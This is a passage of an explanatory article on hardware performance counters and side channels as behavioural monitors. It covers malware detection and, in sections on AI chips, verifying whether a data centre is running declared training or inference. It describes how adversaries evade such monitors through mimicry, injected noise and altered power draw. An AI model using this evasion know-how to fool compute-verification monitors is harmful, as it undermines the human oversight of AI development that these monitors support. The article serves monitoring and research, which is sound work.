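# Hardware performance counters as behavioural monitors, and how adversaries evade them

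## What are performance counters, and how can they serve as a monitor?

A performance counter is a register, a small storage cell inside a processor, that counts one kind of low-level event while software runs. It might count completed instructions, or requests for data that the processor's fast memory does not hold. Chip makers provide counters so programmers can debug software and find out why it runs slowly. Since about 2013, security researchers have also tried to use them to recognise malware (software that works against a computer's owner or user) by the pattern of events it causes. In papers from 2026, researchers apply the idea to AI chips and consider whether readings from a chip, or from a sensor beside it, can show that a data centre is doing the computing its operator has declared.

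In both cases, the monitor uses only traces of how a program behaves on the hardware, not file names, source code or the meaning of the data. The monitor's value depends on how much those traces reveal and how much of them an adversary can fake.

### What the counters count

A modern processor guesses ahead about which instructions come next, and it keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. Many events come from that machinery. Das, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, sort events into two groups. Architectural events stay the same from one processor design to another. Non-architectural events belong to a particular design and may change with the next one. Here are three of each, in their classification:

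| Event | What has happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retired | The processor has finished an instruction and kept its result | Architectural |
| Core cycle | The core's clock has ticked while the core was not halted | Architectural |
| Branch instruction | The program has reached a point where it may jump to other code | Architectural |
| Mispredicted branch | The processor guessed the wrong destination for a jump and must discard the work it did there | Design-specific |
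| Last-level cache miss | The last cache before main memory did not hold the requested data | Design-specific |
| Instruction TLB miss | The small table that translates a program's memory addresses had no entry for the next instruction | Design-specific |

The division between architectural and design-specific events changes over time. Intel marks mispredicted branches and last-level cache misses as architectural in its event list for the Xeon 6 server processor, though Das and colleagues had classified both as design-specific. The distinction matters when building a monitor because a detector that relies on one design's events may have no equivalent events to read on another chip.

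A count can also include more than its name suggests. Intel's count of last-level cache misses includes requests from work that the processor began on a wrong guess and then discarded, along with some data that the hardware automatically fetches in advance. Intel's count of retired branches excludes such discarded work.

### Hundreds of events, a handful of counters

Processors offer far more events than they have registers to count them in. In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) report that AMD's Bulldozer design has six counters for 130 available events, and Intel's Skylake has four for 196. Das and colleagues describe Intel cores with three fixed counters, which always count instructions retired and two kinds of clock cycle, and four programmable counters, which software can set to count any supported event.

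Newer chips have more counters, but still few. Intel's Xeon 6 has four fixed and eight programmable counters per core, and some events work on only four of the eight. AMD (2024) lists six core counters per thread for its Zen 5 processors, and separate counters for the shared third-level cache and the data fabric that links the parts of the chip. A Linux kernel patch by the Intel engineer Liang (2024), in *perf/x86*, adds support for laptop and desktop chips on which some events can use any of ten counters.

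Processors have few counters because each one takes extra circuitry. Engineers tuning a program can run it several times and count different events in each run, but a monitor on a live machine can observe each run only once. It could rotate its few counters among many events and estimate the counts it missed, but Zhou and colleagues note that earlier malware researchers avoided this because the measurements were already inaccurate. The designer of a detector therefore has to choose in advance which four or eight events to count.

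Software sets up the counters from kernel mode, the privileged level at which the operating system runs, and can then read them in two ways. With polling, it can read the registers at any time, for example before and after a stretch of code, and calculate the difference. With interrupt-based sampling, it sets a threshold for the count of one event. When the counter passes that threshold, the processor triggers an interrupt, and a small routine records all the counters and starts the next sampling period.

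Polling the counters at regular times gives slices of equal duration, so a program waiting for the disk shows up as a lull, while sampling after a fixed number of instructions gives slices of equal work, however long each takes. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2014) took a sample every 512,000 instructions, which is typically well under a millisecond of running time on the 2.7 GHz processor it used. For one of their comparisons, Zhou and colleagues read the counters at most 100 times a second.

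With either method, the counters record events from whatever program is running on the core, so the operating system has to save and restore them each time it switches programs. A monitor that doesn't account for these switches mixes one program's events with another's, which is one of several sources of error in the counts.

### From counts to a verdict

A counter-based detector is a classifier, a program that assigns labels, that takes counter readings as input. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because it follows the usual steps.

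One study started with 16 events and ran malicious and harmless programs in isolated containers on a Linux machine. It ranked the events by how much each helped to separate the two kinds of program, then cut the list to eight, four and finally two. Reads and writes in the first-level data cache, the one closest to the core, ranked highest. Tang and colleagues shortlisted 19 events from hundreds, guided by earlier studies and their knowledge of malware, then scored each one by how far its readings differed between clean and infected runs.

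Sampling then turns each run into a table with one row per interval and one column per event. The designer usually computes features from these rows, which are the numbers the classifier uses to make its decision. A feature can be as simple as an average or a ratio. For example, the ratio of mispredicted branches to all branches is a better measure of how predictable the code is than either count alone. Tang and colleagues needed more processing because most of their readings clustered near zero, which obscured the small disturbances an attack causes. They applied a mathematical transformation that stretches small differences and combined several successive samples.

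The classifier then learns from correctly labelled examples. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues used 3,700 malicious and 3,700 harmless samples, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. One of their classifiers, a small neural network, labelled 82.3% of the test samples correctly with all 16 events, 79.0% with four and 76.6% with two. Going from 16 events to four, the number an older Intel core can count at once, lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on this dataset.

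The last step is to set a threshold. Many classifiers produce a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless programs, so the choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Some detectors use fixed rules instead of learned models. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Foreman, 2018) describes designs that raise an alarm when, for example, cache misses exceed a preset level. These detectors need little computation and work best where an attack has a known effect on the hardware, but they tend to give more false alarms when the machine runs a wide range of legitimate programs.

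### Learning malware or learning normality

The detector in the example learns what known malware looks like. Tang and colleagues instead trained theirs only on clean runs of Internet Explorer and Adobe's PDF reader, and flagged departures from those programs' normal behaviour. They did this because they wanted to catch the moment when an attacker exploits a bug in a legitimate program and makes it run foreign code. A detector that recognises programs by their signature would correctly report that Internet Explorer was running, even while the attacker's code ran inside it.

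A model of known malware can be very accurate on attacks like those in its training set, but it may miss a modified version. A model of normal behaviour needs no examples of malware, so it may detect attacks nobody has seen before, but it can mistake an unusual harmless program for an attack. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues describe an earlier detector of this type that raised the alarm on ordinary software because of its heavy computation.

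Normal behaviour is easier to define when the permitted work is narrow. Foreman describes ConFirm, a system that checks firmware, the built-in software of a device. Firmware rarely changes, so its developers could record the expected counts at chosen points in advance and treat any departure as suspicious. A web browser's behaviour is less predictable, and a data centre whose operator has declared its work in detail presumably falls somewhere between the two.

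### Why the idea appealed

Performance counters first attracted interest as monitors because they add little overhead. They are already built into the processor and count without slowing the program; only reading and analysing the counts takes time. Tang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.5% when sampling every 512,000 instructions. Ordinary antivirus software relies heavily on checking files for known patterns, and Columbia Technology Ventures points out in *Low-overhead robust malware detection using hardware performance counters*, a notice for a Columbia University invention, that this method lags behind new threats. Botacin et al. trace much of the later interest to a paper at ISCA, a computer-architecture conference, which suggested that counter-based detection was feasible on several kinds of processor.

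The second attraction was resistance to attackers. People often conflate two arguments for this. Foreman argues that attackers will find it hard to tamper with the counters because the counters are part of the chip. This holds for the circuitry, but software configures the counters from kernel mode, so an attacker who controls the operating system has the same access as the monitor. Tang and colleagues instead make an argument about the malware. An attacker can easily rename a file or change which operating-system functions a program calls, but would find it much harder to control cache hits and branch predictions precisely, over both short and long stretches of time, while the malware still does its job.

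The second argument is stronger, and it is a claim about difficulty, which people can test. They can test it through mimicry, which means changing a program so that its readings resemble those of permitted work while it keeps its function. Tang and colleagues concluded that mimicry could weaken their detector, and recommended using the detector only alongside others.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

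Published results use several error rates that are easy to confuse. The invented counts below illustrate them for a detector that checks 1,000 programs, of which 100 are malware.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are harmless (45 of 135, or 33%). Zhou and colleagues write the false discovery rate as F⁺ / (F⁺ + T⁺), where F⁺ is the number of harmless programs flagged and T⁺ is the number of malware programs flagged.

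So the same detector flags one harmless program in 20, and one in three of its alarms is false. The second figure matters most to the people who investigate the alarms. It depends on the base rate, the share of monitored programs that are malware, and it rises as malware becomes rarer even if the detector stays the same.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector labels correctly, is 94.5% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90% because 90% of the cases are harmless. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of malicious and harmless samples, although no real computer has such a mixture.

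### From processors to AI chips

Most of these terms also apply to GPUs, the graphics processors that run much AI work. Here the monitor is a verifier, an outside party that checks what the chips are used for, and the operator running the chips may be the one hiding something. Where a reading comes from therefore matters more than it did for malware.

Telemetry is the data a chip reports about its own operation. Microsoft's *DCGMI* documentation describes a management tool for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs that reports telemetry such as utilisation, temperature and power draw. Some of the tool's figures come from performance counters on the GPU. Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists, for example, the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores (circuits that speed up the matrix arithmetic of AI models) are active. NVIDIA describes these metrics as averages over an interval,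 so they do not identify the operation that produced a value. More detailed readings are possible, but collecting them can slow a program considerably. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a system that reads 24 counters for each operation on the GPU and adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time. Coarse readings on GPUs therefore keep the low overhead that made counters attractive on ordinary processors, but detailed readings like these do not.

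A side channel is a physical or timing trace of a computation, such as its power draw or magnetic field, that reveals something about it. Attackers have long used side channels to steal passwords and encryption keys, and a verifier can use them too. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), considered a verifier who owns a current probe on a GPU's power supply while the operator keeps full control of the GPU. The operator's software cannot simply rewrite the probe's readings, because it does not report them, but the operator can still alter the current by changing the work the GPU does.

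Verifiers most want to distinguish training from inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The chip runs examples through the model, measures the error, works out how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Inference runs the finished model to produce output without changing the weights. Rahman and Tajdari treat whether a GPU is training as the basic question for governance, and point to a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs while allowing inference.

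To test a monitor, researchers need a precise definition of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) divides readings into five-second windows and counts a window as training if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, which updates the model's weights. The paper then compares a classifier that learns from labelled examples of training with a check based on data that contain no training. Malware researchers face the same choice between detectors based on known threats and detectors based on normal behaviour.

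## How accurate are the counts themselves?

Running the same program twice on the same computer with the same input usually gives slightly different counter totals. *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (Weaver, Terpstra and Moore, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of error. An event is non-deterministic if identical runs return different values. Overcounting is a predictable error in which the chip counts certain instructions more than once, so every run gives the same wrong total.

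Overcounting does little harm to a detector trained and run on one chip model, because the error is always the same. It matters more when the detector moves to a different chip model. Non-determinism adds noise on every machine.

### Why identical runs differ

The most common cause is the interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause a program and run operating-system code. A timer sends one at regular intervals. On most of the Intel and AMD chips that Weaver and colleagues tested, each interrupt added one to the program's count of retired instructions, even when they had set the counter to ignore the operating system. Their best guess is that the instruction that ends an interrupt finishes partly after the program has resumed, so the counter includes it in the program's total. Intel still states in its event list for the recent Lunar Lake chips that instruction counting continues during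 interrupts.

Page faults have a similar effect. A page fault typically occurs when a program accesses memory that the operating system has not yet set up for it. Das and colleagues wrote a test program that should have executed 1,543 instructions and caused 512 page faults. The counter read 2,055, which is 512 too many.

Sometimes a count differs between runs because the program behaved differently, not because the counter was wrong. *Can Hardware Performance Counters be Trusted?* (Weaver and McKee, 2008) compared retired instruction counts for standard benchmark programs on nine Intel and AMD machines. Two of the programs looked up data using memory addresses as keys. Linux places a program's data at random addresses for security, so these lookups could take a different number of steps on each run. Across the machines, the standard deviation of the counts was up to 1.07% of the mean. It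 fell below 0.002% after Weaver and McKee fixed the memory layout and corrected for known counting errors.

Counts of retired instructions can therefore be very accurate over a whole program. In one test by Weaver and colleagues, a file-compression program's corrected count varied by only nine instructions in 66 billion. Counts of other events are much less accurate. When Weaver's group ran another program ten times on an Intel Nehalem chip, its count of multiplications averaged 17.7 million, but one run differed from that average by about 2 million. Only a few of the events they examined, such as conditional branches on several Intel designs, were deterministic enough to use without correction.

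They also note that nobody can properly validate counts of cache misses, clock cycles or anything affected by the processor's guesses about upcoming instructions, because the right answer depends on undocumented details of the chip. This is a problem for malware detection because many detectors rely on these events. In *CounterPoint*, Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) also criticise vague event specifications. They used counter readings to uncover several undocumented features of the memory system in Intel's Haswell chips.

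### What counts as one instruction?

On the Pentium 4, one common floating-point instruction counted as two, which inflated one benchmark's total by 2.44%. To check whether such errors remained on later processors, Das and colleagues reran 21 small test programs from Weaver and McKee's study, 100 times each, on three later Intel designs. They knew the correct totals from reading the code. Every program's instruction and branch counts were too high by at least one.

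One odd result came from an instruction that repeats a memory write a million times. The counter showed 253 instructions and 246 branches, although the program contained no branches. Page faults explained the branches. Das and colleagues called the instruction figure an undercount, but Weaver and McKee had found the same discrepancy and considered the count correct, because the processor manuals treat the whole repetition as one instruction. The dispute is partly about definitions, but a detector's designer still needs to know which definition the chip uses.

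Software can correct some of these errors by also counting interrupts and subtracting them. *Profiling counters and their implementation*, the documentation for a Rust profiling library, lists an instruction count corrected this way for Intel and AMD chips. The correction works on totals at the end of a run, but Weaver and colleagues point out that it fails when a counter has to trigger a sample after an exact number of instructions. Tang and colleagues' malware detector collected its data with this kind of sampling.

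### Errors that come from the measuring

Some detectors do not save the counters when the core switches programs, and check which program is active only when they read the counters. If the core has switched programs since the previous reading, the new reading includes another program's events and misses some of the monitored program's own. Das and colleagues recorded 11,735 switches during one minute of running a single malware program. They estimated that about 15% of the data for that program was contaminated or incomplete as a result.

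The measuring software also affects the counts. *How Small Can a Measured Region Be Before perf Counters Lie?* (2026) compares two ways of measuring a short piece of code on Linux, using one machine of each type. In the standard method, the program asks the operating system to start and stop the counters, while in the other it reads the registers directly.

| Processor | Extra instructions, standard method | Extra instructions, direct reading | Code needed for an error of 5% or less, standard method |
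|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 4 | about 3,000 | about 390 | about 98,000 instructions |
| Intel Skylake | about 11,200 | about 405 | about 393,000 instructions |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | about 10,800 | about 405 | about 393,000 instructions |

With direct reading, about 12,000 instructions were enough on all three. The two Intel chips are eight years apart but have almost the same overhead, which suggests that the extra instructions come from the operating system and that newer hardware won't remove them.

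Time-sharing causes larger errors. When a user requests more events than the chip has counters, Linux's standard measuring tool, perf, rotates the events through the counters and scales up the results, as *Measuring Software Performance on Linux* (2018) explains. If perf counts cache misses for a fifth of the time and records 1,000, it reports 5,000. This works for steady behaviour, but perf either misses a short burst or multiplies it by five. *BayesPerf* (2021) reports an average error of 58% when 35 events shared the counters of an Intel processor, compared with measuring four at a time.

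A monitor can avoid this by counting fewer events. *SAHM* (2025) used seven, the most that Intel's Golden Cove design could count at once in that study. Readings taken every 100 milliseconds almost exactly matched the overall totals, but more frequent sampling added noise from program switches and from the sampling itself. Tang and colleagues' detector sampled far more often, so it worked in the noisier range.

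### Counters inside virtual machines

Cloud customers mostly run their software in virtual machines, where a program called a hypervisor shares one physical computer among several simulated ones. For years, KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, only emulated the counters. *Mediated passthrough vPMU for KVM* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024) describes how KVM intercepted each request for a counter from software in the virtual machine and passed it to *perf* on the physical machine, where it competed with every other request for the same few registers. In the description of a later Linux *perf* patch, the developers call the resulting accuracy very poor.

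That patch is part of a new design in which the virtual machine uses the physical counters directly, while KVM keeps control over which events they count. Christopherson (2026), in *KVM*, submitted the hypervisor's side of the change in February. The design's developers say it removes the competition for counters and the dropped events that came with it. Some hosts still emulate the counters, and on those, according to Absandze (2026), in *KVM*, the hypervisor has to update the count in software for every instruction it carries out on the virtual machine's behalf, which greatly reduces speed.

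This affects research as well as deployment, because virtual machines are convenient for running live malware. A detector trained on counts from a virtual machine may receive somewhat different counts on a physical one.

### How security researchers treated the problem

Engineers who tune software can usually tolerate small counting errors. *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of a benchmark suite, assumes that a program executes essentially the same instructions on each run, and it records cycles every 100 million instructions. A few stray interrupts hardly matter at that scale, but they matter much more to a detector that judges a program on a few hundred thousand instructions, or on fewer than 20.

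To see how researchers had dealt with variation in the counts, Das and colleagues first reviewed 56 highly cited papers from several fields. In performance analysis, high-performance computing and operating-system support, more than 45% of the papers advised against using counters, mainly because the counts vary and the events differ between chips. They then examined 41 security papers, all of which recommended counters. Only four (10%) acknowledged non-determinism, and none tried to correct for it.

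I read the contrast between fields with some caution because Das and colleagues chose the 56 papers from among those that mentioned the problem. That choice doesn't affect the finding about the security papers.

They also argue that a variation of 1 to 5% in the counts can make a detector perform poorly, because many detectors look for small differences between suspicious and normal behaviour. Their experiments looked at two particular sources of error, and did not test this claim directly by adding 1 to 5% of noise to a working detector.

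### The experiment on exploit prevention

The first experiments concerned return-oriented programming, in which an attacker uses a bug to string together short fragments of code already in the program. Each fragment ends in a "return" instruction whose destination the processor mispredicts, so the attack causes a run of mispredicted returns with very few instructions between them. An existing detector by Wang and Backer raised an alarm when six mispredicted returns came unusually close together.

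Das and colleagues ran three known exploits 20 times each on a busy Windows 7 machine, comparing a detector that only sampled the counters with one that also saved and restored them at every program switch. The first raised 77 correct alerts and 2,078 false ones, and the second raised 79 and 2,019, so about 96% of alerts were false in both cases. Saving the counters made little difference because these attacks are so short (one took 27 instructions) that a switch rarely interrupts them.

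Next they varied how often the counter interrupted the processor to take a reading. They still based each decision on six mispredicted returns, so a monitor that took a reading after every two had to add up three readings.

| Mispredicted returns per reading | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.17% | 0.007% |
| 3 | 11.67% | 0.007% |
| 2 | 9.17% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.009% |

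More frequent readings clearly made detection worse, but the false positive rates were too small and uneven to show much of a trend. Each reading needs an interrupt, which adds to the instruction count, and the processor doesn't stop immediately, so the reading is late by a varying amount. This experiment mainly measures the noise a monitor creates itself, rather than ordinary background noise. Das and colleagues went on to show that an attacker can also add noise deliberately.

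### The experiment on malware detection

Malware runs longer than an exploit, so program switches are more likely to spoil the data. Das and colleagues used 313 malware samples from 2006 to 2011 and five ordinary applications, including two web browsers and a PDF reader. They ran each malware sample for one minute in a fresh virtual machine. They recorded five events at the sampling interval Tang and colleagues had used, and gave the classifier four consecutive readings at a time.

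They trained three standard classifiers to tell malware from harmless programs and, in a harder task, to assign readings to one of 15 classes (14 malware families and Internet Explorer). They scored the results with the F-measure, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

| Task | Sampling alone | Counters also saved at each switch |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless, average of three classifiers | 87% | 89% |
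| 15 classes, decision tree | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| 15 classes, nearest neighbours | 66.5% | 73.9% |
| One family ("delf"), decision tree | 62.1% | 94.1% |

The gains were uneven, and three families scored slightly worse with the cleaner data. These families attach their code to other files in similar ways, and the classifiers confused them with one another under both methods.

### Can classifiers absorb the noise?

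A few of the surveyed security papers argue that their methods tolerate noisy counts, for example because they saw only minor variation. Das and colleagues accept that this may be true for some of the papers. Their own malware experiments partly support it, since contamination worsened the results by only two percentage points when the task was just to decide whether a program was malicious. A classifier can learn to ignore noise if the same noise appears in its training data.

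That condition held in this experiment, where the training and test data came from the same machine under the same load. It may not hold for a detector that is trained in a laboratory and then run on an office computer. The argument also fails for finer distinctions, as the "delf" family shows, and it doesn't apply to a fixed rule like the one for return-oriented programming, which involves no training.

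Saving the counters at each context switch made the counts cleaner, but the classifiers still confused Internet Explorer with malware more often than Das and colleagues thought acceptable in practice. Most of the remaining error therefore probably has another cause, such as malware and ordinary programs producing similar counts. The researchers concluded that counters were too fragile to be the only source of evidence for these uses.

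### Getting better counts

Das and colleagues recommend that researchers save and restore the counters whenever the processor switches programs, and reproduce their findings on different processor designs. Security researchers should also deal explicitly with non-determinism and overcounting, especially where an adversary could influence the counts. Papers should explain how the counters were set up, because Das and colleagues had difficulty getting even basic details of the setup from many of the papers they surveyed. They also advise against comparing counter results with those of other profiling tools, because the tools follow different counting rules.

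*HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows most of this advice and gets predictable counts. It monitors a program inside an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system cannot read, on a chip with the open RISC-V design, and counts only deterministic events. Trusted software turns the counters on just before the program runs and off as soon as it stops, then subtracts its own small, fixed contribution. Pott and colleagues can therefore calculate from the program's code which counts each permitted path could produce, and their design never rejects a valid path.

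Because their system relies on exact counts, Pott and colleagues cannot use cache misses or any other event that varies between runs. Even with exact counts, the system detected few violations in long or complicated stretches of code, because loops may repeat any number of times and many different paths add up to the same totals. They could improve detection by measuring at more points in the program, but each extra measurement slows the program down.

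## Can counters tell malware from ordinary programs?

Between 2013 and 2017, several studies reported counter-based detectors that caught more than 90% of the malware in their tests. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on almost 2,000 programs and got much weaker results. The results differ partly because the researchers gave their detectors different tasks, and partly because some of the tests were easier than real use would be.

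### Recognising known families

In the 2013 ISCA paper that started much of this research, John Demme and six co-authors recorded counter readings from programs on Android and Linux devices and trained standard classifiers to separate malware from harmless software. The reasoning, as Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues summarise it, is that malware from one family does the same job even when its code differs. A program that collects a phone's location data must still collect it after its author rewrites the code, so it should go through similar phases and produce similar readings. Demme's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Overcoming the Intuition Wall*, includes a malware study of this kind, and he adds that the resulting detectors were simple enough to build into secure hardware.

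The 2013 detector reached over 90% accuracy on Android malware with a false positive rate below 10%, according to Singh, Evtyushkin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Detection of Kernel-Level Rootkits Using Hardware Performance Counters*. On Linux rootkits, which are malware that alters the operating system to hide an attacker's presence, it reached about 70% at a false positive rate of 10%.

*A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that the detector's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, also varied between malware families, from 25% to 100%, with a median of about 80%.

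Published accounts of this test differ. Singh and colleagues describe a detector that was trained on existing malware and then recognised new variants, while Zhou and colleagues list the paper among those that tested on programs used in training. In both accounts, the detector was trained on malware from the same family, so the test did not cover entirely unfamiliar malware.

### Noticing an attack inside a familiar program

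Tang and colleagues, who had all worked on the 2013 paper, designed their next detector for a different task, noticing when an attacker took over Internet Explorer or Adobe's PDF reader. The attacks they used had three stages. The first used return-oriented programming, which reuses the program's own code, to get past a memory protection. The second was a short piece of foreign code that downloaded the third, a payload such as a keystroke recorder.

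To collect clean data from Internet Explorer, Tang and colleagues visited the 20 most popular websites and several others in random order. For the PDF reader, they downloaded 800 documents and kept half of them for testing. They ran everything in a Windows virtual machine. For Internet Explorer, they report that the detector flagged 100% of the sampling intervals that contained an attack and 1.1% of the clean ones.

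Some stages were easier to detect than others. Tang and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious sample a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With the best choice of four events, the model scored 0.995 on the downloader in Internet Explorer. The same events gave only 0.68 on the reused code fragments, which ran for about 2,200 instructions on average. Each sample covered 512,000 instructions, so even samples containing the fragments were almost entirely ordinary browser code. Tang and colleagues got their best results in tests that combined several samples, and they left this stage out of those tests.

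Scores for the PDF reader were slightly higher, reaching 0.999 for the downloader. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reader behaves more consistently because its inputs vary less than a browser's.

The training data contained no attacks, so this was a better test of detecting unfamiliar attacks than recognising a known family would be. However, the researchers used labelled recordings of attacks to choose which four events to count. They also generated all the attacks with one toolkit, and the same events may work less well on attacks built in other ways.

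### Finding new rootkits

Singh and colleagues studied rootkits, which the 2013 detector had handled badly. Most real rootkits combine several tricks, so the researchers wrote five simple ones, each hiding one kind of thing in one way. A rootkit is hard to monitor because its code runs when other programs request information from the operating system. The researchers therefore monitored their own test program, which repeatedly requested lists of files, running programs and network connections.

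The researchers' Intel chips could count only four events at once, so recording all 244 candidate events took 61 runs of 45 seconds each. From 500 of these combined recordings with a rootkit and 600 without, the researchers picked the 16 most informative events. Two rootkits that hid different things by the same method affected mostly the same events, while two that hid files by different methods shared none of their most important events. The readings therefore depended more on the method of attack than on its purpose.

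Four of the five rootkits used hooking, which redirects the operating system's internal calls through the attacker's code. The fifth edited the system's records directly, so none of its code ran while the test program was working. Singh and colleagues found no event that revealed it.

They then trained classifiers on recordings of their own five rootkits and 20,000 clean recordings, and tested them on 100 samples from five real rootkit families. The test set had 4,000 infected and 4,000 clean recordings.

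| Classifier | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (linear) | 99.91% | 0% |
| Decision tree | 67.43% | 0.001% |
| Naive Bayes | 51.22% | 0.52% |
| One-class support vector machine | 100% | 49.81% |

A support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two classes of examples, made almost no mistakes. The one-class version, trained only on infected recordings, flagged every infected recording in the test but also half of the clean ones.

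This is good evidence that counters can reveal a new rootkit if it uses a known method. But the task was unusually narrow, because every recording came from the same test program and the classifier only had to detect a change in how that program ran. Zhou and colleagues count this study among those that used the same programs for training and testing. That fairly describes the clean recordings but not the rootkits, since the real rootkits appeared only in the test.

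### A larger test on real machines

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how counter-based detection would work under more realistic conditions. They reviewed eight earlier studies, including the three above, and found at least two weaknesses in each. Common weaknesses were small samples, the use of virtual machines, and too little repetition with different training data.

To check whether virtual machines affect counter readings, Zhou and colleagues ran two benchmark programs ten times in a virtual machine and ten times directly on the same computer. No event's readings matched perfectly between the two setups, and most matched poorly. Some malware also stops misbehaving when it detects a virtual machine. They therefore ran all the programs in their main experiment directly on 15 computers with Windows 7 and AMD Bulldozer processors.

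The researchers downloaded 1,000 malware samples and kept the 962, from 35 families, that ran for more than a minute. They compared these with 962 harmless programs from ordinary software collections. For harmless programs with a window, they used a tool to send random clicks and keystrokes. They ran each program 32 times, for one minute each time, and restored a clean copy of Windows after every malware run.

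Zhou and colleagues chose which six of Bulldozer's 130 events to count by recording all of them for seven office programs and applying principal component analysis, which summarises many numbers with a few while losing as little information as possible. They kept the six events that preserved the most information. Three were data-cache accesses, memory loads and memory stores, and the others were rarer events such as instructions that flush the cache. The researchers divided each run into 32 intervals, added up each event's counts in each interval, and reduced the resulting 192 numbers to 12 for the classifiers.

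Their method of choosing events favoured those whose readings are easy to summarise, and the seven programs were all harmless, so nothing in the method favoured events that separate malware from other software. Tang's and Singh's groups both chose events for that purpose. A different set of six might have given better results, although four of the events matched those in earlier malware studies.

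Zhou and colleagues also cut the malware off from the internet but left the harmless programs connected. They argue that both kinds still worked properly, but malware that waits for instructions from a server may have done little.

### Testing on programs the detector has already seen

Zhou and colleagues call the readings from one run a trace. One way to hold back a tenth of the data for testing is to pick traces at random. With 32 traces per program, this leaves a typical program with about 29 in the training set and three in the test set. The other way is to hold back a tenth of the programs, along with all their traces.

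Splitting by trace can inflate the scores because the classifier may learn to recognise individual programs instead of anything that malware has in common. If it learns one malware sample's pattern of loads and stores, it will label other runs of that sample correctly, but this won't help with a sample it has never seen. Zhou and colleagues point out that if every program were known in advance, a monitor would not need machine learning. It could identify each file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents.

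They tested six classifiers with both splits and reported F1 scores, where F1 = 2PR / (P + R), P is precision and R is the detection rate. They also ran ten-fold cross-validation 1,000 times, shuffling the data before each run. Each run divided the data into ten parts and used each part once for testing.

| Classifier | Single test, split by trace | Single test, split by program | Mean of repeated tests, split by trace | Mean of repeated tests, split by program |
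|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.84% | 81.29% | 83.75% | 83.61% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.59% | 80.22% | 82.28% | 82.20% |
| Decision tree | 83.39% | 80.22% | 82.17% | 82.13% |
| Neural network | 78.75% | 35.66% | 74.00% | 73.69% |
| AdaBoost | 75.01% | 70.32% | 72.27% | 73.43% |
| Naive Bayes | 14.32% | 9.90% | 12.15% | 12.21% |

In the single test, every classifier did worse on new programs. The neural network's score fell by more than half because it caught only 22% of the malware. But over the 1,000 repetitions, the average scores for the two splits were almost the same, and AdaBoost did slightly better on new programs.

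In the repeated tests, splitting by program instead of by trace mainly made scores vary more from one test to the next. For the random forest, three standard deviations came to 2.3 percentage points when splitting by program and 1.3 when splitting by trace. Zhou and colleagues' own tests suggest that unrealistic splitting had little effect on the average score, although they present it as a major reason for the high scores in earlier studies.

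Splitting by program may not have been strict enough to show the full effect. The 962 malware samples came from only 35 families, an average of about 27 each, so most test samples probably had relatives in the training set. A harder test would hold back whole families from training.

The low scores under both splits are stronger evidence against counters than the difference between the splits. The experiment used equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 67% (50% precision and a 100% detection rate). The random forest's 81 to 85% is moderately better than that, and AdaBoost's 70% on new programs in the single test is barely better.

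### How many ordinary programs would it flag?

Zhou and colleagues report a false discovery rate above 20% in their repeated tests. In their single test on new programs, however, four of the six classifiers had rates between 9% and 17%. They estimate that a detector with a 20% rate would wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 program files in a default Windows 7 installation.

That calculation is mistaken. Zhou and colleagues derived the 20% from the median precision in the 2013 study and multiplied it by the number of files. That 20% is a false discovery rate, but the number of harmless files a detector flags depends on its false positive rate. They repeat the calculation in their conclusion with a rate of 15%, which gives 198 files.

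Their other results allow a better estimate. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless traces, the false positive rate is R(1 − P) / P, where R is the detection rate and P is the precision. On new programs, the random forest had a detection rate of 78.44% and a precision of 84.36%, which gives about 14.5%, or 192 files. Their figures were therefore roughly right despite the faulty method. A detector that flags almost 200 files on a clean computer isn't usable on its own.

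### Ransomware inside a text editor

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. Zhou and colleagues added ransomware to Notepad++, a text editor, and tested whether their classifiers could tell the altered editor from the original. They trained the classifiers on 90% of their malicious and harmless programs.

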